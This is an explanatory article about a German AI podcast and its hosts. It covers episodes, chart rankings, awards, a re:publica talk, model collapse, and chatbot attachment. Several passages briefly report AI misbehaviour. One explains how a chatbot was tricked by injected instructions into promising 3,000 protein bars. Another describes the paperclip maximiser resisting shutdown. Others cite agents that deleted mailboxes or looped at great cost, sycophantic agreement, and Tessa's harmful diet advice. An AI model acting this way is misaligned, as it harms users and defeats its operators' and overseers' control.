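Two of the three hosts usually present each episode. Of ten episodes from April to August 2024, Schmalzried presented eight, and Kilg and Espenlaub five each. A guest co-presented one episode, and Christian Schiffer, an editor on the programme who heads BR24's internet desk, co-presented another. The episodes lasted 28 to 42 minutes. Each covered one subject, such as whether self-driving cars had finally arrived, and nearly all closed with a regular feature in which the hosts described what they had done with AI.

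Schmalzried told Kronenbürger, in *AI in newsrooms Between a tool and a turning point*, that the hosts' personalities matter because a human perspective helps to keep an audience's trust when anyone can generate a convincing voice. The team wanted listeners to recognise the hosts and understand their backgrounds. Kilg has worked at a technology company and in a broadcaster's AI department, and the episode notes mention both. The notes list her as an innovation manager on 21 May 2024 and as Chief AI Officer on 20 August, which helps to date her new post at DW.

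Her experience building AI products helped on 7 May 2024, when she and Espenlaub explained how users get chatbots to break their operators' rules. The episode covered how Kilg had got a chatbot to promise her 3,000 protein bars. These tricks work because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the customer's message as one stretch of text, with no firm barrier between them, so it may follow a customer's message that looks like a new instruction. Alexa's human-written replies did not have this weakness.

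The notes to that episode link to a more serious case, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in February 2024 for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about a refund. The tribunal said the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Kilg had made much the same excuse as a joke a few weeks earlier, in the programme for *Anna and Eve*.

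### Audience and awards

The Berlin literature festival's page *Marie Kilg* calls the programme "Germany's most successful AI podcast". *Gregor Schmalzried*, from the technology think tank and community 1E9, ranks it first among German-language podcasts on AI. Espenlaub has also worked for 1E9, so its endorsement is not fully independent. Another event biography, Accelerate Tomorrow's *Gregor Schmalzried*, calls it only "one of the leading AI podcasts" in the German-speaking market.

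None of the three includes listener figures, but the chart positions show that the programme is popular. From 25 to 29 July 2025 it ranked between third and sixth among science podcasts on Apple's German chart, and between 56th and 73rd among all podcasts. On Spotify it was eighth or ninth in science. However, such charts mostly reflect recent listening and new followers, and five days of rankings are weak evidence of popularity over three years. The charts also do not compare AI podcasts with each other. Ranking it against Deutschlandfunk's *KI verstehen* ("Understanding AI"), for example, would require figures for both. "One of the leading" is therefore well supported, while "most successful" is plausible but unproven.

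Kilg's biographies mention "journalist of the year" honours but disagree on whether these cover only 2023 or both 2023 and 2024. The trade magazine *medium magazin* runs the awards and invites each year's winners to join the next jury. Its lists of invited winners for 2023 (*Die Stamm-Jury*, 2024) and 2024 (*Die Stamm-Jury*, 2025) include none of the podcast's three hosts, so it is very unlikely that any of them won a category in those years.

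They may have come second or third, since the lists leave out runners-up. 1E9 says that Schmalzried was "among the #2" science journalists of the year in 2024, which suggests a shared second place. Kilg and Espenlaub may have shared it with him as a team, although 1E9 does not name them. A placing for 2023 is also possible, but the jury lists are not enough to confirm it.

### The AI apocalypse

Kilg and Schmalzried had probably worked together before the podcast. They gave a talk at re:publica called "Wir verhindern die KI-Apokalypse (mit KI)", or "We prevent the AI apocalypse (with AI)". The abstract in her Speakerinnen profile, *Marie Kilg*, is undated, but the talk was most likely given at the June 2023 conference, because the abstract describes ChatGPT as something everyone has just got to know and introduces the pair as a bot expert and an internet journalist, without mentioning the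 podcast.

They proposed to look for several kinds of apocalypse and try to find an antidote to each with the AI tools then available. In one, an AI destroys humanity to save the planet. In another, AI puts everyone in creative work out of a job. In a third, AI spams the internet until people suspect a robot behind every comment. Only the first requires a machine far more capable than people, since cheap, good-enough output would suffice for the other two.

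The abstract is comic, and in it the pair admit that they try every new tool quickly, partly because they fear it will replace them. They also ask whether generative AI could quickly lead to superintelligence, an AI far superior to people, and whether models might soon write convincing novels or become conscious. They leave these questions for the talk.

The abstract leaves out a harm that people were already experiencing, the poorly paid labelling work that Kilg described to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung that year. She thought it important for users to know about this work because AI looks like magic, as if something very capable had come from nothing.

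On 14 May 2024, she and Schmalzried devoted an episode to whether an AI could kill everyone. They began with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a very capable AI has the single task of making as many paperclips as possible. It gathers energy, factories and raw materials to make more, and it prevents people from switching it off because that would stop production. It does not hate people, but it takes the resources they need.

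The episode then turned to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. This is hard because people leave most of what they want out of an instruction. Someone who orders paperclips, for example, wouldn't think to specify that the factory shouldn't destroy the town. Similarly, the AI in the re:publica abstract destroys humanity to save the planet because it pursues the stated aim and ignores everything else.

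The hosts also looked at where the fear comes from. Their sources included Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning about AI and an article on effective altruism, a movement in which many people take the danger seriously. This history can explain why some people find the idea gripping, but the fear may still be justified. The hosts spent about six minutes on the question "Echte Gefahr oder Spinnerei?", roughly "real danger or crankery?". The published notes do not include Kilg's answer.

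On 20 August 2024, the hosts returned to the subject of AI-generated text spreading online and discussed a paper in *Nature* on "model collapse", the decline that can follow when models learn from their own output. Developers train new models on text from the web, and more and more of that text comes from older models. Rare things disappear first, because a sample of a model's output may not include them. If a model uses a certain phrase once in every 1,000 sentences, and developers train its successor on 1,000 of those sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the phrase is missing from them. A successor that learns from nothing else then has no example of it. Over several generations, the output becomes narrower and stranger. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping enough human writing in the training data, so human text becomes more valuable as AI-generated text becomes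 more common.

### Attachment to chatbots

In the same 2023 interview, Kilg warned about falling in love with a chatbot or trusting its advice. She said people have only known human-like communication from other people, so they respond as if a person were there and have to get used to the fact that nobody is. She warned that others could exploit this reaction.

She also thought advice affects people differently when something seems to be speaking to them than when they read it. Her example, an American chatbot that gave harmful tips to people with eating disorders, was probably Tessa. The National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline in 2023 after the chatbot recommended cutting calories. Tessa had started with prewritten replies, much like Alexa, before the company running it added generative AI.

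Kilg pointed out that emotion recognition is a separate branch of AI, so people chatting with ChatGPT should not assume that it is analysing their feelings. The warning is fair, but a chatbot can respond to a user's mood without a separate emotion detector. Its answer depends on all the words in a message, including the angry or sad ones, and it can produce a soothing reply that makes it seem more like a real listener.

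She was more relaxed about children than these warnings might suggest. She described an AI tutor as a mix of imaginary friend and learning program. It could help with homework, make up stories and change its personality if the child wished. It would also have more time for each child than schools can easily pay people to give. She did not want it to replace teachers, because a person can sense a question that a child cannot yet put into words and can be proud of what the child has learned.

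She considered politeness to a chatbot harmless only if people remember what it is. A young child with an imaginary friend that answers back is much less likely to remember, so her argument gives a reason to be cautious about such a tutor.

The podcast discussed the commercial side on 4 June 2024, in a live episode on whether society should ban artificial people. Kilg appears in the credits, but Espenlaub and Schiffer presented the episode, so its arguments are not evidence of her views. According to the notes, AI companies had discovered that more lifelike chatbots bring more attention and money. The notes cite the joking, almost flirtatious voice of OpenAI's GPT-4o and link to "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted to outlaw AI that passes for human.

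Kilg's known position is milder. In 2019 she wanted the law to ensure that users could find out who was behind a bot. Such a rule would help people complain or avoid fraud. It would do less about emotional attachment, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know exactly what it is.

### Do AI agents have goals?

In 2023, Kilg said that a machine has no goal at the start of the day, and she repeated the idea in the programme for *Anna and Eve*. Most people then knew AI as a chatbot that waited for a question. With an agent, a program gives a language model a task and some tools, such as access to a mailbox. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

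AI agents make her statement seem dated. A person who asks an agent to tidy an inbox sets the task, but the agent works out the steps, which may include some that nobody wanted. Küch and Spiegel interviewed the consultant Inna Vogel about such failures in *Zwischen Kontrolle und Chaos*, their podcast episode on autonomous AI. She described overeager agents that deleted entire mailboxes or data collections, and others that got stuck in endless loops and ran up enormous costs. An owner can also give an agent a standing task and a timer, so that it does have a goal at the start of the day.

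Kilg could reply that people still choose the task, the tools and the permissions. Professor Gummadi supports part of this in an interview with Max Planck Forschung (2026). He explains that an AI model is a neural network that does nothing on its own and becomes active only through the computing environment around it, which people build. Vogel also expected agents to need human supervision for the foreseeable future.

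This reply explains where a goal comes from but does not show that the goal is safe, because the paperclip maximiser also got its task from a person. Kilg may be right that a machine wants nothing, but a broad task could still lead it to do serious damage.

Training can also produce tendencies that users did not ask for and developers may not have wanted. Schmalzried complained to Kronenbürger that AI often accepts everything as good, and said he wanted one that did not blindly support his suggestions. A likely cause is the human feedback that Kilg described, since people tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them.

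Her conclusion about responsibility is more convincing. When an agent deletes a mailbox, someone gave it permission to delete messages and someone decided it did not need to ask first. It is easier to examine and correct those decisions than to determine whether the agent "wanted" anything.

In 2023, Kilg called the AI systems "we have right now" tools, but she did not extend this to all future ones. She does not appear to have said publicly since then whether agents have changed her mind. Her Frankfurt keynote in May 2026 was about getting staff to trust and try AI. On 9 September 2026, she was listed for a 90-minute panel at the Berlin literature festival with the author and programmer Aya Jaff, the cultural theorist Wolfgang Ullrich and the journalist Eva Wolfangel. The festival's page on her lists the event but not what she said there.
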